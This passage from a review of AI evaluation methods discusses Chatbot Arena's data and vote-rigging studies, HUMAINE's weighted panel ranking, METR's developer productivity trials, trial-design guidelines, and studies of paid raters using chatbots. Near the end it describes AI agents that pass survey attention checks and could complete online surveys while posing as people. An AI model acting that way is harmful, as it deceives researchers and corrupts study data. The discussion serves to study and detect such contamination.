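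Arena objected to an estimate that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the low estimate covers only fully open-source models and leaves out open-weight ones such as Llama. The paper's current figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%. Arena also says it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is reasonable for a website, but it gives the leading companies more data.

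Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data help by training a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result isn't a gain in Arena's own ranking. The model improved little on other kinds of task. The experiment is good evidence that developers can train for Arena-style questions, but it doesn't show how many places in the ranking any company has gained by doing so.

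Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Scores for models that no longer appear are less reliable because they come from older prompts and opponents. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this in the paper. Their interest in the ranking is a reason to check the figures against Arena's corrections, but Arena does not deny that large companies tested many private versions.

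### Dishonest votes and influential votes

Because anyone can vote, people can try to rig the ranking. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, since an attacker can often recognise a model from its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. The researchers worked with Arena's developers to add defences, such as checks for automated voting.

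*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred votes could be enough to raise a model's ranking. The most efficient strategy was to vote in every battle instead of waiting for the promoted model to appear. This works because the scores are linked, so a vote between two other models can still move a rival down. Both studies used offline copies of the voting system, so they show that Arena was vulnerable in early 2025 but not that anyone had rigged it.

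A few votes can change which model ranks first, even when all the votes are honest. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. Both were votes against GPT-4-1106-preview, then in second place, and in favour of models ranked 43rd and 45th. The scoring method gave it a high probability of winning those comparisons, so each defeat lowered its score more than a loss to a close rival would have. With the two votes removed, it overtook another version of GPT-4 to rank first.

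| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| American professional basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena (websites built by AI) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers based on web searches) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking was less fragile because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. A simpler explanation is that it compared only six models, which were probably further apart in quality. The basketball figure also shows that a ranking can be fragile even without careless judges, because a few results decide the order of two competitors who are almost level.

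The two votes were also the most damaging that the researchers could find, and removing two at random would almost never matter. Their result is a good reason to treat the top two models as tied, but not to dismiss the whole ranking. Arena publishes confidence intervals that show such ties. But Huang and colleagues found that in some of Arena's rankings, a model could lose its sole first place if a few votes were removed, even after accounting for the intervals.

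### HUMAINE's paid panel

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE as a way to address Arena's reliance on unknown voters and quick verdicts. All three researchers work for Prolific, whose panel the PRISM researchers also used. They report that 23,404 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom earned £9 an hour comparing 28 models.

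They recruited for 22 strata in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each country had three age bands (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over) and four ethnic groups. The United States also had three political groups, and the United Kingdom had five. The strata overlap, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 25 belongs to three of them.

Participants chose their own topic and wrote to two unnamed models at once. Both models received the same messages, which makes the comparison fair, but a follow-up question prompted by one model's answer may not suit the other's. Participants had to send at least three messages. An AI model checked for careless messages, and participants who received three warnings (less than 1.6% of the sample) were removed.

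Participants then chose A, B or a tie on five questions:

- how well the model did the task and reasoned
- its style of communication
- how smoothly it adapted to the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- which model was the overall winner

In a pilot study, 514 Americans rated six models on 30 qualities. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers reduced the 30 qualities to the first four questions and added the fifth.

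The dataset contains 119,890 judgements, with five answers per comparison, so it covers just under 24,000 comparisons. This is much less independent evidence than 119,890 separate comparisons would provide.

Earlier write-ups give smaller totals. Prolific's *HUMAINE* reports 27 models and 21,352 completed sets of answers, while an early abstract of *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* gives 21,352 as the number of participants. People could take part once for each stratum they belonged to, so these totals may overstate the number of individuals. Prolific's *Product Updates* later reported nearly 27,000 evaluators and 29 models.

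### From answers to a ranking

HUMAINE uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that treats a tie as a separate outcome. For each comparison, it calculates three probabilities:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

The number η (eta) is A's advantage over B for a particular rater, and ν (nu) reflects how readily people choose a tie on that question. The advantage has two parts:

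η = (A's skill − B's skill) + (A's group adjustments − B's group adjustments) / √3

A model's group adjustment is the sum of its bonuses or penalties for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing this sum by √3 keeps the combined effect on about the same scale as the effect of one trait.

Suppose that A's skill is 0.30 higher than B's, and that ethnicity and politics make no difference. A's age adjustment is 0.20 higher than B's among people under 35, equal in the middle group and 0.20 lower among people aged 55 or over. For an older rater, η = 0.30 − 0.20/√3, or about 0.185. If ν is 0.22, then e^η is 1.20, e^−η is 0.83 and Z is 2.25. A wins with probability 1.20 / 2.25, or 53%. The same calculation for each age group gives:

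| Rater's age | η | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 0.415 | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| 35–54 | 0.300 | 58% | 10% | 32% |
| 55 or over | 0.185 | 53% | 10% | 37% |

All three groups prefer A, but the older raters are much more divided. ν would be higher on a question with more ties, such as trust and safety. If ν were 3.7 and everything else stayed the same, an older rater would call a tie 65% of the time.

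To produce a ranking for the whole population, Petrova and colleagues weight each group's adjustment by the group's share of the population. Suppose 29% of adults are under 35 and 39% are 55 or over. The weighted average adjustment for age is then 0.29 × 0.20 − 0.39 × 0.20 = −0.02. Divided by √3, this lowers A's overall advantage from 0.30 to about 0.29. The change is small because the adjustments for the young and the old nearly cancel out.

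Finally, the researchers calculate each model's expected score from one match against each of the others, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. With 28 models, the maximum score is 27.

Petrova and colleagues weight by census data, but neither country's census asks about party support, so the political weights must come from another source. The formula also assumes that age has the same effect whatever a person's ethnicity or politics. They checked this assumption on the rate of ties. Among Americans it held well for combinations of age and politics, but less well for combinations that included ethnicity. In the United Kingdom some combinations were too rare to check reliably, with only 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK.

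### Age and ties

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the version of the ranking that Petrova and colleagues published, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came second. Many lower-ranked models had scores too close together to separate.

Raters differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the United Kingdom, the corresponding ranks were second and tenth. Chance also affects ranks when models have similar scores, but the groups were broadly similar in size, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why age had about twice the effect of the other traits.

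Ties made up 10% of answers about the overall winner, but 65% of those about trust, ethics and safety. Most conversations probably gave people nothing to judge on these points, though the models may have been equally safe. Participants mainly asked for information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking, and the form had no "not applicable" option. The high rate of ties is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally trustworthy. To compare models on safety, researchers would need to give participants situations where an unsafe answer is possible.

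The rankings on individual questions are also less certain than the overall result, because the paper states in one passage that Gemini came first on every question and in another that DeepSeek's model led on communication style.

### Comparing the two rankings

Petrova and colleagues don't compare their ranking with Arena's for the same period, and comparing published totals from different months is unreliable because both projects keep adding models. Both projects have released data on models from 2025, so researchers could in principle make a fair comparison by taking the models and months that overlap and analysing both sets of votes with the same method.

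If the rankings differed, the kind of rater would be only one possible reason:

| | Arena | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone who visits the site | Prolific members in two countries, recruited by group |
| Pay | None | £9 an hour |
| Subject | Whatever the visitor wants to ask | Any topic the participant chooses |
| Minimum length | One message | Three messages |
| Answers | A, B, tie, both are bad | A, B or tie, on five questions |
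| Known about raters | Very little | Age, ethnicity, politics and country |

Prolific argues that open sites probably attract too many people who are good with technology. HUMAINE's results suggest that if Arena's voters are also mostly young, its ranking will favour models such as Magistral Medium. But nobody can work out the size of the error without knowing the voters' ages.

Arena has an advantage in its prompts because many visitors arrive with a question of their own and have some reason to care about the answer. HUMAINE's instructions ask for a topic relevant to the participant's life, but participants still have to think of one because the study requires it. However, some of Arena's visitors come to test the models, and their trick questions are no closer to ordinary use than topics invented for a study.

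HUMAINE's panel still consists of people who signed up for paid studies, and weighting cannot correct for that. The weights leave out education, income and experience with AI. Some panel members may also use AI to write their messages. The results cover only two countries, so they don't show what people in India or Brazil prefer.

Prolific has a commercial interest in the comparison too. In *End-to-end evaluation and training data. Managed for you*, it advertises evaluation services and access to more than 300,000 participants. A paper that shows the weaknesses of open voting and the benefits of recruited samples also promotes that business. But Petrova and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can check the analysis.

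HUMAINE is the better starting point for choosing a chatbot for the general public in the United States or the United Kingdom, because it shows whether a model's appeal depends on age. Arena is more useful for comparing new models quickly, or for tasks that few people on a general panel would try, such as programming. Neither HUMAINE nor Arena is a good guide to whether an answer is true.

### Who counts as the public

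The Tom's Guide article *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th* calls HUMAINE's paid participants "the public". In *Who is the public?* (August 2026), the researcher Jessica Dai questions such uses of the word and considers three possible meanings: people who use AI, people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem. She argues that the choice matters because it affects which concerns researchers will hear about.

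Arena's voters are AI users, who can describe real experience with AI but whose views may differ greatly from other people's. Dai cites polls in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. People who never use a chatbot may also oppose new data centres, but they can't express that by choosing between two answers.

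HUMAINE uses a recruited panel. Dai describes a trade-off between naturalism and control. Records of ordinary use show what people did, but not why they did it or what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask study participants about both, but only people who agree to take part, and pay influences who agrees. Academic studies typically offer up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. Dai and the other participants at a workshop she organised were unsure how these rates affect who takes part.

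*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third approach, in which people who interact with a particular AI tool can report experiences they think were problematic, and the organisers combine the reports over time. Such a system could reveal a rare fault that neither Arena nor HUMAINE would detect, because a typical vote compares two answers to an everyday question. It would be much worse at measuring how common the fault is, because a hundred reports might come from a thousand users or a million, and people harmed without realising it would not report anything.

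## Trials in which people work with and without the tool

A randomized user trial assigns people at random to work with or without the tool, then compares how well or how quickly they do the same kind of work. The comparison estimates what people who used the tool would have achieved without it. Votes, scores and complaints can't show this, because they record what people think of a tool or its output.

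Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a tool differ from those who don't. Programmers who pay for an AI assistant may be more ambitious than their colleagues, and might finish more work even without it. Random assignment puts roughly similar shares of keen and reluctant people in each group, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the tool.

Researchers can choose at random which people use the tool, or which tasks each person does with it. In the second design, the same person works sometimes with the tool and sometimes without it, so differences in skill between people have little effect on the comparison.

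Some trials of AI coding tools measured success by counting lines of code or changes submitted. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out that AI can raise both numbers without getting more done, by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. They avoided this by having developers define each task before random assignment, then measuring how long it took.

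### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker and Rush work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. For the trial, they recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Some came from the researchers' professional networks, and the team approached others who were active contributors to popular projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

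Each developer listed real jobs that their project needed, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For the other jobs, they still had search engines, some of which use AI internally. The developers typically recorded their screens, and they reported the time they spent on each job, including time spent on changes that a project reviewer asked for.

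Becker and colleagues calculated the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The researchers also used the developers' predictions to adjust for the difficulty of each task, which reduces the noise in the estimate. Over 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval +2% to +39%). They had expected to take 24% less time, and after the trial they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

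The evidence that the developers misjudged the effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The interval implies that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, which meets the usual 5% threshold but not the 0.5% that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims. But even the lower end of the interval, a 2% slowdown, is 22 percentage points away from the time saving the developers thought they had made.

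The developers reported their own times and knew when they were using AI, so their beliefs could have influenced the times they reported. Since they believed AI was helping, this bias would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one. Becker and colleagues also examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, including the developers' limited experience with Cursor and the projects' high standards. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other nine.

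The programmers in the sample each knew a large, mature project very well, so an assistant had less to contribute. Earlier research tended to find larger benefits for less experienced workers. The tools date from early 2025, so the 19% figure does not measure what programmers can do with the tools of late 2026.

### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to measure the effect of newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks. METR kept the same design but paid developers $50 an hour.

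| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither result by itself rules out that AI made no difference. Six of the original 16 didn't return, and those who preferred to keep using AI had the most reason to stay away, so the change from +19% to −18% may not mean that better tools turned a loss into a gain for the same people.

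Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the data from their trial unreliable, mainly because more developers now refused to take part if they had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. As a result, the trial left out the people who expected most from the tools.

Developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. The cut in pay probably made developers less willing to risk having to do such tasks without AI, though METR thinks the main reason was that they expected more from AI. The trial can't separate the two causes because the tools and the pay changed at the same time.

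Time also became harder to record. A developer might set an AI agent to work on a bug, spend 40 minutes on something unrelated, and then check the result. The bug was open for 50 minutes but took perhaps ten minutes of the developer's attention. Someone running several agents at once has no simple way to divide their time among the tasks.

Other problems arose after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI, in which case the trial was comparing times for work that differed in quality or completeness.

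METR concludes from conversations with participants that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it treats the trial as very weak evidence of how much. Participants' impressions of their own speed had been wrong in the first trial.

### How withheld tasks change the result

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 120 minutes without AI. With AI, six take 126 minutes each because the developer has to correct the tool's mistakes, and the other four take 48 minutes each.

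| Tasks submitted | Total without AI | Total with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,200 minutes | 948 minutes | −21% |
| Eight (two of the quick ones withheld) | 960 minutes | 852 minutes | −11% |
| Six (all four quick ones withheld) | 720 minutes | 756 minutes | +5% |

AI saves this developer 21% of their working time. If the developer withholds from the trial two of the four tasks that AI helps with most, the trial measures about half of that saving. If they withhold all four, it measures a slowdown.

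The coin toss can't prevent this error because it only divides up the tasks that developers submit. A larger trial can't prevent it either, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. The +5% correctly measures how AI affects only the tasks that this developer is willing to do by hand. As people rely more on AI, those tasks become a smaller and less typical part of their work.

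### An outside estimate of the bias

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) uses METR's published data to estimate how large the bias might be. Across the whole sample, AI cut completion times by an estimated 6%. The estimate is 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. In a model that lets the effect differ between developers, the largest estimated time saving for any developer is 25%.

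If developers withhold tasks because they expect AI to help, and AI does help more with such tasks, the trial understates the benefit. The difference between 12% and 5% is only weak evidence for this, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, deliberately chose a threshold that gave a large difference, and didn't include confidence intervals.

TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing tasks and developers by assuming that half of each had stayed out. For developers in the sample, it assumed that savings were 6% on the observed tasks and seven points higher, or 13%, on the missing ones, which averages 9.5%. The seven points are the difference between 12% and 5%. For missing developers, it assumed the 25% savings of the best performer in the sample and added the same seven points for missing tasks, which averages 28.5%. The average of these two figures is 19%, and TFD's own calculation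 comes to 20%.

TFD gives the 20% as an illustration, not a best guess. The true figure could be higher, because nobody knows whether the missing developers resemble anyone in the sample. The job that would have taken two hours instead of 20 is a saving of 90%, compared with 25% for the best performer.

### Six possible redesigns

METR lists six other ways to study developers' productivity. Each would repair part of the problem, but most would introduce or worsen another.

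| Design | What it repairs | What it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or withhold tasks | Higher cost per hour, and a short burst may not resemble normal work |
| Records of ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | No random comparison group |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and the keenest users can take part | People misjudge their own speed |
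| The same fixed task for everyone | Nobody can choose which tasks to submit | The task may be unlike participants' own work |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No need to recruit developers | Measures the agent, not a person using it |
| One coin toss per developer | Less scope for withholding tasks | More developers refuse to join, and the result is less precise |

The last design can be much less precise. Suppose typical speed varies by about 40% between developers, and the times for one developer's tasks vary by about 60%. With 57 developers doing 14 tasks each, a coin toss for each task gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A toss for each developer gives about 22 points, because a group that happens to include several fast workers will look as if the tool had helped them. Under that design, half the developers also have to give up AI completely, which is worse than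 giving it up for half their tasks.

METR has since tried questionnaires and a fixed task. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026), which would reduce the time needed for the same work by 67%. In the second trial, the reduction for returning developers was 18%, which corresponds to working only about 1.2 times as fast.

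The survey also asked how much more value people produced with AI, and the median answers to three versions of this question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Value can rise less than speed because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but wouldn't have spent a week on the chart without AI.

There are good reasons to doubt these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who find AI useful may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR judged both claims too high. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, although the developers in the first trial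 were working more slowly with AI at that time. The two groups did different work and the questions weren't the same, and the survey can't show whose impression was right.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), all participants tried to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

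This design gives developers little reason to refuse to take part, because everyone gets a capable AI model, and nobody can withhold a task. Counting only active human time also makes it clearer how to treat the minutes when an agent works alone. But the study compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. METR presents the study as a pilot of the method, and because it used a single task, it can't show whether the 1.8 would hold for a different kind of research.

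### Medical decisions by the public

People who have no settled habit of using a tool are easier to recruit for a comparison group. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues also required less of that group than METR required of its developers. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 participants to one of three chatbots or a source of their own choice. They had worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain.

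The trial contains two comparisons. The randomized one, between people who had a chatbot and people who used any source they liked, shows that offering the chatbot did not help. People with a chatbot did worse at naming a relevant condition, and The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* reports that they were no better at deciding what to do than people using other methods, such as an ordinary internet search.

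The other comparison, between the models working alone and people using them, shows how much of a model's ability is lost in conversation. The gap was more than 60 percentage points for naming a relevant condition, but much smaller for deciding what to do. For that decision, Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives just over 56% for the models alone and about 44% for people using them. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that someone who can't name an illness may still realise that it calls for an ambulance.

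The trial's organisers emphasise different causes. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) blames the chatbots' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory conducted the study, told Science News that the models have the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from them. The models' high scores when tested without users support Mahdi's explanation, as do the transcripts in which users left out important symptoms. But a chatbot for the public has to cope with incomplete messages, so failing to ask for the missing symptoms is also a fault in the tool.

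Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, to test whether they could have foreseen the problem without recruiting anyone. These simulated users did not predict the failures of the real ones. A simulated patient probably passes on the details in its instructions more completely and clearly than a person would. This result weakens Kulveit and colleagues' case for using simulated users in early rounds of testing, at least until someone has compared the simulation with real people on the same task.

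The participants were imagining an illness from a written scenario, so they couldn't notice a further symptom or feel frightened by one. A real patient has more information than the scenario contains and more reason to keep asking questions. Although the sample resembles the British public demographically, people may handle their own illness differently from one described to them.

### Keeping people to their assigned condition

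In an online trial, researchers can't easily stop the comparison group from opening a chatbot in another window. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking which tools people use, for example with activity logs or screen recordings, and defining in advance what counts as compliance. One possible rule is that a person must use the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks.

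Researchers should compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, regardless of whether people followed the rules about using AI. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis. If they removed people who broke the rules, the groups would no longer be comparable, because those who secretly use AI may be the ones who find the task hardest.

Suppose that 40% of people solve a problem without AI and 60% solve it with AI. Suppose also that 20% of the comparison group secretly use AI, while 10% of the AI group never open it. The comparison group's success rate rises to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%, and the AI group's rate falls to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. The measured gain is 14 points, although using AI adds 20.

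An analyst with good records can recover the effect of 20. Assignment raised the share of people using AI by 70 points, from 20% to 90%, and 14 / 0.70 = 20. The guidelines call this the complier-average causal effect and recommend it as a second analysis. It assumes that assignment affects people only by changing whether they use AI. A hospital that wants to know the effect of offering staff a tool still needs the 14, because some of its staff won't use the tool either.

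This correction wouldn't have fixed METR's second trial, because most of the trial's problems came from people and tasks that were never randomized, so there were no data on them to adjust. An intention-to-treat analysis would have to include tasks that developers abandoned after randomization, but an unfinished task has no completion time. Researchers who expect people to abandon tasks could instead measure the share of tasks finished by a deadline, which counts abandoned tasks as unfinished.

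### How many people a trial needs

The guidelines also give advice on sample size. When there is no earlier evidence, researchers should plan to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much individual results typically vary. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of people per group is about:

n = 2 × (a + b)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, a depends on the significance threshold, and b depends on the power. For the recommended 0.5% threshold, a is 2.81, and for 80% power, b is 0.84. With d = 0.4, each group needs about 167 people, or about 330 in all. With d = 0.3, each group needs about 296, or nearly 600 in all. At the usual 5% threshold, a is 1.96, and the totals fall to about 200 and 350.

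Comparing how much the tool helps novices and experts requires four times as many participants, for a total of 1,300 to 2,400. Few teams can recruit that many professionals. METR needed fewer because each of its developers worked both with and without the tool.

Many of the other recommendations are about keeping the comparison fair. The people without AI should get the same screen layout with the AI features switched off, so that the effect of a better interface is not mistaken for the effect of the AI. The researchers should use one fixed version of the model throughout, and graders shouldn't know who had AI. The guidelines also recommend checking for harms such as over-reliance and loss of skill by asking both groups the same questions.

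One template for stating a trial's result limits the claim to the people, tasks and period that the trial covered. Under this template, METR's first result would be roughly that, among 16 experienced developers working on their own mature projects between February and June 2025, allowing AI increased completion time by an estimated 19% (interval +2% to +39%) compared with banning it.

The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better trials. They accept that some teams will struggle with the demands but offer no lighter version, on the grounds that strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. This is hard to reconcile with the pace of AI development, since a team that spends a year recruiting 600 people will report on a model that many users have already replaced. The guidelines cite interviews with 16 people who have run such trials,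 which describe the same difficulty with changing models and with participants whose experience of AI keeps changing.

### Power or description in small laboratory trials

Some trials can't be large because participants need equipment, supervision and several days. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a standard biology procedure. Five had a chatbot and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the chatbot finished, compared with one of the five without it.

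If the chatbot made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about half the time. With groups this small, one person's result changes the success rate by 20 points. The paper says three of the five people in the internet group had succeeded by the end, but it describes only two successes, one on the first attempt and one on the second. The chatbot group's lead after two attempts was 20 points if three is correct and 40 points if two is correct.

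Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such trials shouldn't aim for statistical power, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather collect a detailed record of each participant, with several measurements at each stage of the work. They also suggest dividing the work into stages so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next.

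The guidelines take the opposite view of sample size. Variation between people is a weak argument against them, because the more people differ, the more of them a trial needs before the differences average out. With five people in each group, even the most extreme result, in which everyone with the tool succeeds and everyone without it fails, would not meet the 0.5% threshold. Chance would produce a split that extreme, in either direction, about 0.8% of the time.

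But some findings from a detailed record don't depend on an average. Users at Los Alamos reported that the chatbot's long answers slowed them down, and a developer can act on that without knowing how common the problem is. The guidelines also recommend interviews, chat logs and screen recordings, so the two approaches conflict only when there isn't enough money for both.

Recruitment and supervision limited the Los Alamos trial as much as its size did. The participants were employees of a national laboratory, who may be more comfortable with technical instructions than other beginners. Staff also helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that because of this help, the internet group's results don't show how hard the task is for a beginner working alone. A larger trial in which staff gave the same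 help would have measured the combined effect of the chatbot and an expert more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown how the chatbot affects someone working without an expert.

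## Studies of whether paid raters do the work themselves

A paid rater who works at home can ask a chatbot for the answer, and the study then records the chatbot's judgment as a person's. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise text. They estimated from keystroke records and text-classification software that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, object that the task was unlike typical survey research. Chatbots summarise well and many people find summarising tedious, so the estimate is a poor guide to how often raters use a chatbot to choose the better of two answers.

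The error in a study's result depends on what share of the ratings come from AI and how far the AI's choices differ from people's. Suppose 60% of people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B, but the AI that some raters consult picks A 90% of the time. If 1% of the ratings come from the AI, A's measured share is 60.3%. It rises to 63% if 10% do, and to 72% if 40% do. An agreement coefficient wouldn't reveal the problem, because raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to give the same answer.

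### Help, delegation and infiltration

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that much of the literature confuses three situations:

- A person takes the survey but consults a chatbot about some of the questions.
- A person gives the link to one survey to an AI agent, software that can read and operate web pages by itself, and the agent completes the survey.
- An AI agent lives inside a panel and completes surveys there without human involvement.

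Showing that raters get help with some answers and showing that agents do all the work require different evidence. A pasted answer may show that someone had help with one question. An agent that can finish a questionnaire still has to open an account, build a credible history and avoid the panel company's checks to do this every day. The consequences also differ, since a person who gets help with one rating may still give an honest opinion on the rest.

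### The Westwood dispute

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI respondent on standard attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them carefully should get right. The AI passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a person. The result supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how many such respondents exist, and Westwood acknowledges that nobody had measured precisely how common the problem was.

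Westwood and Samuel Frederick then looked for AI use on a real platform, using typing speed and pasting as signs of it. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 4.4% from that work and a projection that AI use at this level would inflate one survey result by 2.3 percentage points.

Rothschild and colleagues reply that a demonstration of what an agent can do is not evidence of contamination in the field. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the agent's code, and Westwood and Frederick for not providing their questionnaire, sampling plan or analysis. Keeping the code private is defensible because other people could use it for fraud, but the reason for not sharing the questionnaire is less clear. Rothschild and colleagues also say the field estimate is probably too high for an ordinary study,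 because they saw no sign that Westwood and Frederick had used the known methods for discouraging or filtering out AI use.

Of the five people who signed the reply, Andrew Gordon works at Prolific and David Rothschild used to advise it. Both also worked with Veselovsky on a later paper that the reply cites as evidence that countermeasures work. *PNAS*, the journal that published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. These facts don't rebut the objection that pasted text is evidence of people getting help, not of agents operating in a panel.

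Van der Stigchel and colleagues raised another concern about Prolific, suggesting that unusual response times in one of their own datasets might come from bots. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that unusual times do not imply bots. Van der Stigchel's team accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), but still considers bots a real danger.

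### Matching chat histories to submissions

Sehgal and colleagues looked for ChatGPT use in workers' chat histories rather than guessing at it from the text of an answer or how it was typed. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and searched for messages sent while a study was open. An AI model then judged whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. The records cover 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

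Workers had used ChatGPT to help with 7,100 of the submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%), and the rate did not detectably rise over the period. But 68% of the workers had used it for a study at least once. The share of workers can be this much higher than the share of submissions because the average worker made about 1,750 submissions.

Twenty-one workers, 5% of the sample, made 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. The other workers averaged six or seven assisted submissions each. Even the 21 had help with only about one in 18 of their submissions.

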